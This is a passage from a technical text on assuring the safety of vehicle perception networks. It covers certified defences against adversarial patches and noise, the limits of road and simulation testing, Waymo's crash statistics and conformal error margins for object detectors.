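- the probability of B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Label A is sure to win as long as the first number is larger than the second. Because Φ always increases, we can compare the expressions inside it:

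Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ.

Rearranging gives ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, with pixel values from 0 to 1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.326, and R is about 1.16. A change of size 0.5 could lower the probability of A from 99 to 91 percent and raise that of B from 1 to 9 percent, so A would still be much more likely than B. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no radius larger than R can be certified from p_A and p_B alone.

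This radius is small for an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker changes each value by t, then ‖δ‖ = t√150,528 ≈ 388t, so the guarantee holds only for t up to 1.16/388 ≈ 0.0030. That is 0.76/255, or about three quarters of one brightness level. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) states the general rule of dividing the Euclidean radius by the square root of the number of values.

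A sticker instead makes large changes in one part of the image. If a 35-by-35-pixel sticker changes each of its 3,675 values by 0.5, then ‖δ‖ is about 30, which is 26 times the radius.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This left at most a 0.1 percent chance that a given certificate was wrong. Certifying each ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. With 100 copies, the program could produce a label without a certificate in 0.15 seconds, but it returned no label for 12 percent of the images. An attacker can cause such failures deliberately, so the vehicle needs a safe response when it gets no label.

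Noise also lowers ordinary accuracy. The best classifier for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67 percent of ImageNet images correctly, and 49 percent of all images were both correct and certified. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44 and 12 percent.

### Smoothing in high dimensions

Stronger noise gives a larger radius, but it eventually hides the picture. To protect against a change of up to 8/255 in every value at once, we would need R ≈ 388 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2. With p_A and p_B as before, σ would have to be about 5.2, or about five times the range from black to white.

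Other kinds of noise have the same limitation. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that to guarantee robustness when every value in an image may change by up to ε, the noise added to at least 99 percent of the values must have a variance that grows in proportion to the number of values. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each value, and finds that within this family the normal distribution does essentially as well as any other as images get larger.

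The result of Blum and colleagues applies to guarantees that must hold for every possible f, so a method that examines a particular network, such as branch and bound, can do better. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image has four times as many pixels in each direction, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so engineers could use four times as much noise. R and the square root of the number of values would then both be four times as large, and the guarantee per value would stay the same.

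But averaging works only if the network doesn't need the detail that the extra pixels add. Car makers fit sharper cameras partly to see distant pedestrians who are only a few pixels tall, and averaging would blur them.

### Certified defences against patches

Another defence, PatchCleanser, published in 2022, assumes that a patch is limited in size but can change each pixel by any amount. It covers parts of the image with blank squares called masks and checks whether the label changes. The masks overlap so that wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely.

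Before any attack, engineers apply every pair of masks to the clean image, including each mask paired with itself. They certify the image if the classifier gives the correct label every time. With 36 masks, this requires 666 predictions.

Now suppose someone adds a patch. The program first applies each mask on its own. If all the labels agree, it returns that label, which must be correct because M hides the patch and gives the correct label. If they disagree, the program takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every other mask in turn. It accepts the minority label only if the label never changes. A wrong label can't pass this test, because adding M hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, M passes, because it hides the patch wherever the second mask goes. If no minority label passes, the program returns the majority label, which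 must then be correct.

This proof is exact and involves no sampling, but the certificate is hard to obtain for traffic signs. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign can hide the digits, which are the only difference between a 30 sign and an 80 sign. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested square patches that covered 2.4 percent of the image, with masks more than three times that area. They trained the classifiers on signs partly covered by these masks. The results below are percentages of 2,000 German test signs.

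| Classifier and training | Correct with the defence, no attack | Certified | Correct with the defence, under one actual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8 | 1.7 | 72.8 |
| Small network, with masks | 93.2 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1 | 4.8 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7 | 60.0 | 85.7 |

No patch of this size could reduce accuracy on these images below the certified figure. The last column is higher because it shows accuracy under only one method of attack, which had targeted the classifier without the defence. All the patches were digital, so printing, glare and viewing angle did not affect the results.

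Larger patches are harder to certify against. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) tests a method for guaranteeing that the true label stays among the network's top few guesses. The method certified 29.9 to 57.3 percent of images against patches 96 pixels wide.

Saxena and colleagues' guarantee covers one small square patch, but not several separate stickers, as in the 2017 attack, or a poster over the whole sign. It also assumes that the car has already found the sign and cropped the image around it. Engineers need the clean image and its correct label to issue the certificate, but a car on the road has neither. *MRCert* (2026) works towards certificates for images that may already contain a patch.

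### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) ask whether any classifier could avoid these attacks. They treat an image with n values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. If a set fills at least half of the cube, almost all the remaining volume lies within a short distance of it. When a classifier has many labels, most of them each cover less than half the cube. For each of these, the other labels together cover more than half, so almost every point with that label is close to a point with a different one.

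Their theorem turns this into a probability. Let U be the highest density that a class of images reaches anywhere in the cube, where 1 means an even spread. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, the probability that a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε is at least

1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

If U = 1 and ε = 1, this is more than 99 percent, whatever the classifier's design. A distance of 1 is tiny in a cube whose opposite corners are 388 apart.

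But images spread evenly over the cube look like static. Photographs of stop signs occupy a tiny part of it, so their U is enormous. Even if they filled a box half as wide as the cube in each of the 150,528 directions, U would be at least 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 182. That means changing every value by nearly half the brightness range, which would ruin the image for people too.

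Pal and colleagues developed this objection into a theory in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023). They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in small parts of the input space, and that a stronger form of concentration guarantees that one exists. They also built a provably robust classifier for data near flat, low-dimensional surfaces, though they acknowledge that real data may not have this structure.

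Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then measured real images at several resolutions. The volume each class occupied shrank exponentially as the resolution increased, so the assumption behind the inevitability theorem fails. Yet attacks became easier at higher resolutions for every kind of network they tested. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the networks' design. A robust classifier may therefore be possible in principle, but no one has proved that training can find one for street scenes.

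### Excluding the attacker

A manufacturer could exclude attacks from the car's operational design domain. That would make it easier to argue that the car is safe inside the domain, but the risk of leaving the domain without noticing, λ × u × h, would remain. Attackers influence all three factors. They decide how often to attack, they prefer methods that the car won't notice, and they can choose a place where an error does the most harm. Suppose a car meets an attack once in a million hours, never notices, and causes harm one time in ten. Attacks then add a risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour, as much as all the risk inside the domain in the earlier example.

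Exclusion is more convincing where somebody enforces it. The operator of a fenced depot can keep strangers away from the signs and check the cameras for scratches every morning. A fence is less effective against lasers, which Sato and colleagues aimed at their target from 110 metres away. The operator would also have to block the view from outside.

A vehicle can also try to detect the attack. Sato and colleagues expect jamming to be easy to recognise, because it leaves a distinctive random pattern of points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) adds that those points contain almost no information about the real scene. The vehicle may therefore be able to detect that its lidar data is unusable, and slow down or stop. That prevents a collision with the hidden pedestrian, but it also lets an attacker stop the vehicle at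 will.

Security standards deal with attackers separately from random failures. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, requires manufacturers to list possible attacks and rate how harmful and how feasible each one is. The feasibility rating can be based on the time, skill, knowledge and equipment an attacker would need, and it is a grade, not a probability. UN Regulation No. 155, which many countries apply when approving vehicles, also requires manufacturers to monitor for new attacks after sale and respond to them.

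Continued monitoring matters because feasibility ratings go out of date. In the earlier physical attacks on lidar that Sato and colleagues surveyed, the fastest target moved at 5 km/h and the longest range was 15 metres. A manufacturer could reasonably have rated an attack on a car at 60 km/h as very difficult until Sato and colleagues carried one out. Neither the standard nor the regulation sets a minimum certified accuracy for a perception network. A manufacturer can use a patch certificate as evidence of protection against a small sticker, but needs a separate argument for a poster or a laser.

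## Estimating failure rates from tests and road miles

Ordinary failures, unlike attacks, have a stable rate if conditions stay the same. Engineers can run a system many times, count its failures, and calculate which failure rates are compatible with the count. The simplest case is a test with no failures.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5 percent when

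p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate p. If the true rate were higher, a test of this length would produce at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

Durand and colleagues set a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach for their runway detector. Demonstrating that would take 30,000 approaches without a missed runway, which a cargo airline could manage. Demonstrating the target for a catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, would take 3 × 10⁹ hours without one. That is about 342,000 years for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

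*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the same calculation for cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a manufacturer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

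Showing that the car is better than people takes many more miles if the difference is small. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the car's true fatality rate is 20 percent below the human rate, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at 95 percent confidence. Injuries are more common than deaths, so the same comparison for reported injuries needs only 161 million miles.

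### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) shows why it is hard to predict long-term reliability from a failure-free record. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). When s equals t, this is one half, so a program must run for a billion hours without failure before we can give it even odds of surviving another billion.

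Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good development practice, experience with similar systems, and the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs. They concluded that none of it was strong enough to make up for the limits of testing.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers the obvious way to reduce the testing needed, which is to run two separately written programs and rely on at least one being right. If each fails in one hour out of 100,000, independent failures would coincide in only one hour out of 10 billion. But someone has to show that the failures are independent. Doing so directly means counting how often both programs fail together, which takes as much testing as demonstrating the original claim.

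Both papers show only that testing can't demonstrate this level of reliability, not that software can't achieve it. Authorities accept conventional aircraft software largely based on development assurance. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) think ultra-high reliability is possible for such software because it has a specification, but unlikely for learned models, which don't have one. The argument for a network's reliability therefore has to rely more on testing, even though networks aren't tested for longer than other programs.

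### Starting from prior confidence

A manufacturer usually knows something about a car before its first mile on the road. Strigini, Zhao and others developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to use this knowledge while assuming as little as possible. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

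Let p be the human fatality rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Suppose that design reviews and simulation have made an assessor 90 percent confident that the car's rate is at most a tenth of that, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻⁹. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would need a probability for every possible rate, which nobody can supply. The conservative method needs only the one statement, and it then finds the least favourable set of beliefs that agrees with it. Here, that means putting 90 percent on a rate of exactly ε and the other 10 percent just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

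0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn)).

This reaches 95 percent after about 76 million miles, little more than a quarter of the 275 million that the zero-failure bound requires.

The saving depends on the assessor's initial 90 percent confidence. If the assessor starts only 50 percent confident, the requirement is 300 million miles, more than with no prior, because the method assumes the worst about the remaining 50 percent. The difficulty is then justifying the initial confidence rather than driving the miles.

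For some conventional programs, an assessor might claim a good chance that the software contains no faults. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the failure rate is exactly zero, the probability that the software will run without failure for another period as long as the test is at least 97 percent, compared with 50 percent in Littlewood and Strigini. This is the only version of the argument that comes close to ultra-high reliability. It doesn't work for a pedestrian detector because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, failures of learned models are too easy to find for anyone to believe that one is perfect.

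### Error rates on test images

Road tests count failures of a whole vehicle. To measure the network alone, engineers estimate its *generalisation error*, the probability that it gives a wrong answer for a new input. Bensalem and colleagues define this over the operational profile, which assigns each input its probability of occurring in service. Under that definition, a classifier's generalisation error is the same as the probability of failure on demand used in industrial safety standards.

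Let p be the true error rate and p̂ the rate on n independent test images. Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

To bring p̂ to within t = 0.001 of p with 95 percent confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and get n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.001²), or about 1.84 million images. The number is large because the inequality holds for any error rate, including 50 percent, where random variation is largest. If the network made no mistakes, 3,000 images would be enough to show that p is below 0.001, using the zero-failure bound. The result also applies only to the average, so finding a margin for each single output requires other methods.

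Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe where such a bound fits into certification. The report is the second joint publication by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. In their process, developers choose one network before the final test and use its test result as a performance guarantee in the aircraft's safety assessment. They must later check that the guarantee still holds when the network runs on the aircraft's own hardware.

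A test set loses value when developers use it repeatedly. If they try a hundred networks and keep the best, that network may have scored highest partly by luck. They can allow for this by requiring all hundred estimates to be accurate at once, which raises the number of images needed from 1.84 million to about 4.15 million. This works if they chose the hundred networks in advance. If they use each result to adjust the next network, nobody can say how many networks to allow for. Cima and colleagues therefore want strict control over any repeated evaluation.

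Wrong labels also matter at this precision. If one image in 500 has the wrong label, the measured error rate can be off by 0.002, twice the tolerance, however many images there are.

### Why a million frames are not a million tests

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent tests, but a network's errors come in runs within each encounter with a pedestrian. The 1.84 million images that a camera records in 51 hours at ten frames a second are therefore not 1.84 million independent tests. Engineers can meet the requirement by treating each encounter as a single test and using the fraction of its frames that the network gets wrong. They then need 1.84 million separate encounters, however long they record each one.

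Durand and colleagues' final test set had 3,488 images from nine flights. If the images were independent, the inequality would put the true error rate within 2.3 percentage points of the measured one. If we count each flight as one test, the margin is 45 points, which is close to useless. The right margin is probably between the two, because images from the same flight differ in distance and angle but share the weather, the camera and often the runway.

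### Bounds from the size of the network

Learning theory offers another bound, which needs no separate test set. It uses the network's error on its training images and allows for every network that training could have produced. The calculation is the same as the correction for a hundred networks, but with far more networks. A network with 10 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2 to the power of 320 million possibilities. With a million training images, the margin is about 10.5. An error rate can't be more than 1, so this bound rules nothing out. To shrink the margin to 0.001, engineers would need about 110 trillion images.

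This count is crude, but better measures of a network's complexity face a more basic problem. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained standard networks on photographs with random labels. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly, but with ten possible labels assigned at random, they would be wrong on about 90 percent of new photographs. A bound on the error rate that depends only on the type of network and the number of images has to hold for these networks too, so it can't be much lower than 90 percent. A useful bound has to take account of the particular network or its data, and a held-out test set is the simplest way to do that.

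### What Waymo's fleet has shown

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock could reasonably treat 275 million miles as out of reach before a launch, since Google's test cars had driven only 1.3 million. Their successor, Waymo, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

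| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row amounts to about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, so chance can't explain the difference. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with an expected 93, and cyclists in 9, compared with 65.

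*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, checked the first 50 million of these miles by a different method. Waymo must report even tiny scrapes to the US government, while human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because no national rule requires companies to publish it.

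Such a record is strong evidence about the car as a whole, but it doesn't measure perception. The count includes every crash regardless of fault, and nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions. In the two-vehicle rear-end collisions that Teoh and colleagues examined, the other vehicle hit the Waymo car 13 times and the Waymo car hit the other vehicle twice. Better perception might not have prevented many of those 13. Other sensors or early braking can also make up for a poor detector, so another manufacturer that bought the same detector could not claim the same crash rate.

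### The human benchmark

The human benchmark varies by city, so a national average would be misleading. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, after Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive within each city. The adjustment can't account for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Both the human and Waymo data exclude freeways and include little driving in snow.

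The human rate also includes a correction for unreported crashes, because Waymo assumes that police records miss 32 percent of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent.

About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. This affects the injury figures but not the airbag figures, since Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in the airbag figures is also 82 percent.

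The rules for what counts as a crash can exclude some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a driver who tried to get around a Waymo car and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison with human drivers omits this crash because it happened on a freeway. It also omits crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car, because police records don't list vehicles that weren't hit. This keeps the comparison fair, but a car that provoked other drivers into crashing would look safer than it was.

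The average for human drivers includes those who are drunk, tired or distracted. That average is the right comparison for estimating how replacing today's drivers would affect road deaths, but it is too lenient for judging whether a car drives as well as a competent person. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites an estimate by the safety researcher Philip Koopman that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths. Showing that a car matches them would take 600 million miles without a death, more than twice Kalra and Paddock's figure.

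The average also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rose to 1.35 by 2022. That rise made the test easier, because the zero-failure bound requires 222 million miles at the 2022 rate, compared with 275 million at the 2013 rate.

### Fatal crashes

There is much less evidence on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none about a third of the time.

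Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it includes them in its serious-injury category, which contains about three crashes. At the human rate from Teoh and colleagues, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If none of Waymo's three crashes was fatal, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference, since a fleet with the human rate would have no fatal crashes only once in 400 times. If all three were fatal, such a fleet would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 percent of the time. These estimates are rough because Waymo's mix of cities has changed since 2024.

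Results for single cities need the same care. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance. A fleet no better than human drivers would have no serious crashes about 15 percent of the time.

### Old miles and new software

Waymo combines the miles from all versions of its software, because dividing them would leave too few for a reliable comparison. Safety researchers often do the same with data on several manufacturers' emergency brakes to see whether the technology works. Combining the miles is a reasonable way to estimate how Waymo's service has affected crash rates so far, but the result doesn't settle whether a regulator should allow next month's version. If engineers retrain the network, the new weights define a different function, which may miss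 pedestrians that the old one detected.

Waiting for each version to accumulate its own record isn't practical. Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so its cars drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, one version would need more than 16 months to cover 275 million miles. Engineers would have to leave it unchanged throughout, even if they found a fault they could fix.

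Miles driven by an old version can still count if there is separate evidence that the new version is no worse. Suppose we are 95 percent confident that the old version's failure rate is below the limit, and 90 percent confident that the new version is at least as safe. In the worst case, the 5 percent and 10 percent doubts add up, leaving 85 percent confidence that the new version is below the limit. A second update with the same 90 percent confidence would reduce that to 75 percent. A company that updates often therefore needs very strong evidence for each change. Waymo says it evaluates each new release against set criteria before it goes on the road, and treats the crash record as a check on that process. The record supports the process, since many releases have passed through it without a visible rise in crashes, but it can't rule out a bad release in the future.

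### Simulating rare failures

Plain random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, even in a simulator that can run more approaches in a day than an airline flies in a year. Suppose a runway detector fails only when the sun is directly behind the runway. If this happens on one approach in 10,000, and the detector fails on 10 percent of those approaches, its overall failure rate is 10⁻⁵. To estimate that rate to within about 20 percent, engineers need roughly 96 failures, which takes about 9.6 million simulated approaches.

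*Importance sampling* simulates the rare condition more often than it occurs, then corrects for the difference. If half of the simulated approaches have the sun behind the runway, instead of one in 10,000, each failure among them counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. In 2,000 approaches, we would expect about 100 failures. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000 = 10⁻⁵, about as precise as before, with nearly 5,000 times fewer runs.

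This works only because we knew where the failures were. The other 1,000 approaches represent almost all real ones, and finding no failures among them shows only that the failure rate in ordinary light is below 0.3 percent, which is 300 times the rate we were trying to measure. Durand and colleagues combine importance sampling with a program that searches the operating domain for likely failures. The search helps, but it can miss a small region where the detector fails.

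In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues measured how much time such methods can save. They drove a real automated car on test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic trained to create dangerous situations. After correcting for the extra danger, they could estimate the car's crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. Cameras can't see simulated cars, so the experiment tested the car's decisions more than its perception.

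Waymo has used simulation to address the shortage of data on deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But people caused all of these crashes, so the sample leaves out crashes that would result from any mistakes only the software would make.

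Every simulated estimate also has an error that more runs can't remove. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to any one set of images. Then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d.

If the simulator never draws a type of glare that occurs on one approach in 10,000, d is at least 10⁻⁴. If the detector fails whenever this glare appears, those failures alone would reach the maximum rate allowed by Durand and colleagues' target, even if the detector passed a billion simulated approaches. They recommend validating any simulator with flight tests. Such tests can show that the simulator is accurate in common conditions, but a few hundred flights will probably not include a glare that occurs once in 10,000 approaches.

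## Error margins for each output, and what happens when conditions change

Even a well-estimated failure rate is an average over many outputs, but a planner deciding how early to brake needs an estimate of how far one particular box may be from the real pedestrian. *Conformal prediction* adds a margin to each output, large enough to contain the true value at a chosen average rate, such as 99 percent. It requires no retraining or access to the network's internals, and it works even when the network is inaccurate, although the margins are then larger.

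### Calibrating a margin

The usual version, *split* conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of labelled images that played no part in training. Suppose that each of n calibration images contains one pedestrian and that the network has put a box somewhere near each of them. Engineers then take four steps:

1. They give each image a score, which is the smallest number of pixels by which the predicted box must grow on every side to cover the true box.
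2. They sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. They choose the share of errors α that they will accept and take the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, or ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
4. They enlarge every future box by that many pixels on each side.

For example, suppose a true box runs from pixel 100 to 140 across and from 50 to 150 down, and the predicted box runs from 104 to 139 and from 48 to 147. The prediction falls short by 4 pixels on the left, 1 on the right and 3 at the bottom, so its score is 4.

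With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 990.99, which rounds up to k = 991. If the 991st score is 12 pixels, every future box grows by 12 pixels on each side.

The 99 percent coverage follows from ranking the score of one new image together with the other 1,000. The proof assumes that the 1,001 images are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Ignoring ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. The margin is large enough whenever that rank is 991 or lower, and the probability of this is 991/1,001, or just over 0.99. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Images drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable, but calibration images from July and a frame from December probably aren't.

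The method gives a finite margin only if k is at most n, which requires n to be at least 1/α − 1. That is 99 images for α = 0.01 and 999,999 for α = 10⁻⁶. With α = 10⁻⁶ and exactly 999,999 images, the margin would be the largest error in the set, so one badly drawn label could determine it.

The 99 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. Some sets happen to contain few difficult images and give margins that are too small. With 1,000 independent images, the true coverage would be between about 98.3 and 99.5 percent for 95 percent of calibration sets.

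### Railway signals

Train drivers on France's secondary lines still read light signals beside the track. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a detector that could assist these drivers. They took 1,395 images from videos filmed from the driver's position on 25 lines, used 700 to calibrate the margins and 395 to test them, and aimed for 90 percent coverage.

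Without margins, the predicted box contained the whole signal in only 10.6 percent of the cases where the network detected it. Margins of a fixed number of pixels raised this to 92.1 percent. Margins proportional to the box's size raised it to 89.4 percent, but they added 21 or 22 percent of the width on each side, 37 percent of the height at the top and 21 percent at the bottom, which more than doubled the average box's area. That may be acceptable if another network then reads the signal from the contents of the box, since the box must contain the whole signal.

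This first study calibrated each of the four sides separately and allowed 2.5 percent of errors on each, so that the total could not exceed 10 percent. This makes the margins larger than necessary when the same box is wrong on several sides at once. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) instead used the single largest error, as in the four steps above, on 3,414 images from 41 lines. It measured the *stretch* of a box, the square root of the factor by which its area grows, so a box that doubles in width and height has a stretch of 2. For the best detector, using the largest error reduced the average stretch from 1.88 to 1.53 and brought coverage down from 96 to 92 percent, closer to the 90 percent target.

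Both studies chose their images by running a detector over the videos and keeping frames in which it found something. The detector's threshold was low, but this method still tends to leave out the most dangerous scenes, those in which a detector finds nothing.

### Objects the network never finds

Error margins enlarge the boxes a network outputs, so they don't help with pedestrians it fails to detect. Suppose a network detects 600 of 1,000 pedestrians, and its enlarged boxes contain 99 percent of those it detects. The guarantee on boxes holds, but the car has a correct region for only 594 of the 1,000 pedestrians.

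In the second railway study, the guarantee on detected signals even favoured the weakest detector. YOLOv5m reported few signals but placed its boxes fairly accurately, so it needed the smallest margins. The ranking changed when Andéol and colleagues counted missed signals as well, and required that on average no more than 10 percent of the signals in an image lie partly or wholly outside the enlarged boxes:

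| Detector | Average precision | Stretch, detected signals only | Stretch, all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 0.23 | 1.35 | No margin is enough |
| DETR | 0.29 | 1.81 | No margin is enough |
| DiffusionDet | 0.45 | 1.53 | 3.22 |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on signals | 0.36 | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, retrained on signals | 0.42 | 1.61 | 3.36 |

Average precision summarises how well a detector finds objects without false alarms, and 1 is perfect. For two of the detectors, too many images had no box to enlarge. For the retrained YOLOv5m, the boxes had to become 13 times as wide and high, because a box around one object had to reach a missed signal elsewhere.

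A better solution is to calibrate the confidence threshold, below which the software discards a detection. *Conformal risk control* extends conformal prediction from yes-or-no errors to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the output becomes more cautious. Here the loss is the fraction of the objects in an image that the network misses. If R(τ) is the average loss on the n calibration images at threshold τ, engineers choose the highest τ for which

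nR(τ)/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term allows for the network missing everything in the new image. With 1,000 images and α = 0.01, the average loss on the calibration set can be at most 0.9 percent.

In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) first calibrate the threshold, then the margins and a set of possible labels for the remaining boxes. They use the same calibration images for both steps, which would normally invalidate the proof, so they calibrate the margins with a slightly higher threshold than the one in use. This makes the margins, if anything, too large.

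They tested this on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. The first step required that, in 98 percent of images, the network return at least as many boxes as there were objects. DETR did so in 98.1 percent. However, the method does not limit false alarms, and DETR had to keep 26 boxes per image, while COCO photographs contain about seven labelled objects on average.

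A missed pedestrian and a false alarm elsewhere still give the correct number of boxes, so counting boxes doesn't establish that they are in the right places. The second step therefore pairs every true object with one of the remaining boxes, even a false one, so that a missed pedestrian counts against the margins. The results depend heavily on the pairing rule. When the rule considered only position, boxes needed a stretch of just 1.06 to contain 95 percent of the objects' area on average, but each box needed 44 possible labels, too many to be of much use to a planner. A rule that also considered the label gave a stretch of 1.40 and about nine labels per box.

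Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, repeated four of these experiments with the detector YOLOv8x and found much smaller margins than the original work had reported. In one case the stretch was 1.24 instead of 4.54. They concluded that the most likely cause was a fault in the published code, which misplaces boxes when it processes images of different sizes together. Coverage was close to its target with and without the fault, because calibration enlarges the boxes until they reach the objects. Good coverage is therefore no evidence that the software works properly. An engineer who calibrated on single images and then ran the faulty code on groups of images would have margins that were far too small.

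### Coverage in fog

Suppose fog makes up 1 percent of the calibration images and of the frames in service. A margin that fails in every foggy frame and in no others has a coverage of 99 percent. This is *marginal* coverage, an average over all conditions. A driver in fog needs *conditional* coverage, which holds for the conditions at hand. Andéol and colleagues note in their work on sequential control that no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every individual image without further assumptions.

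Marginal coverage doesn't limit how errors cluster in time either. To address this, engineers can count each encounter with a pedestrian as one example and use the largest error in that encounter as its score. The margin then holds for every frame of 99 percent of encounters, but n becomes the number of encounters rather than images.

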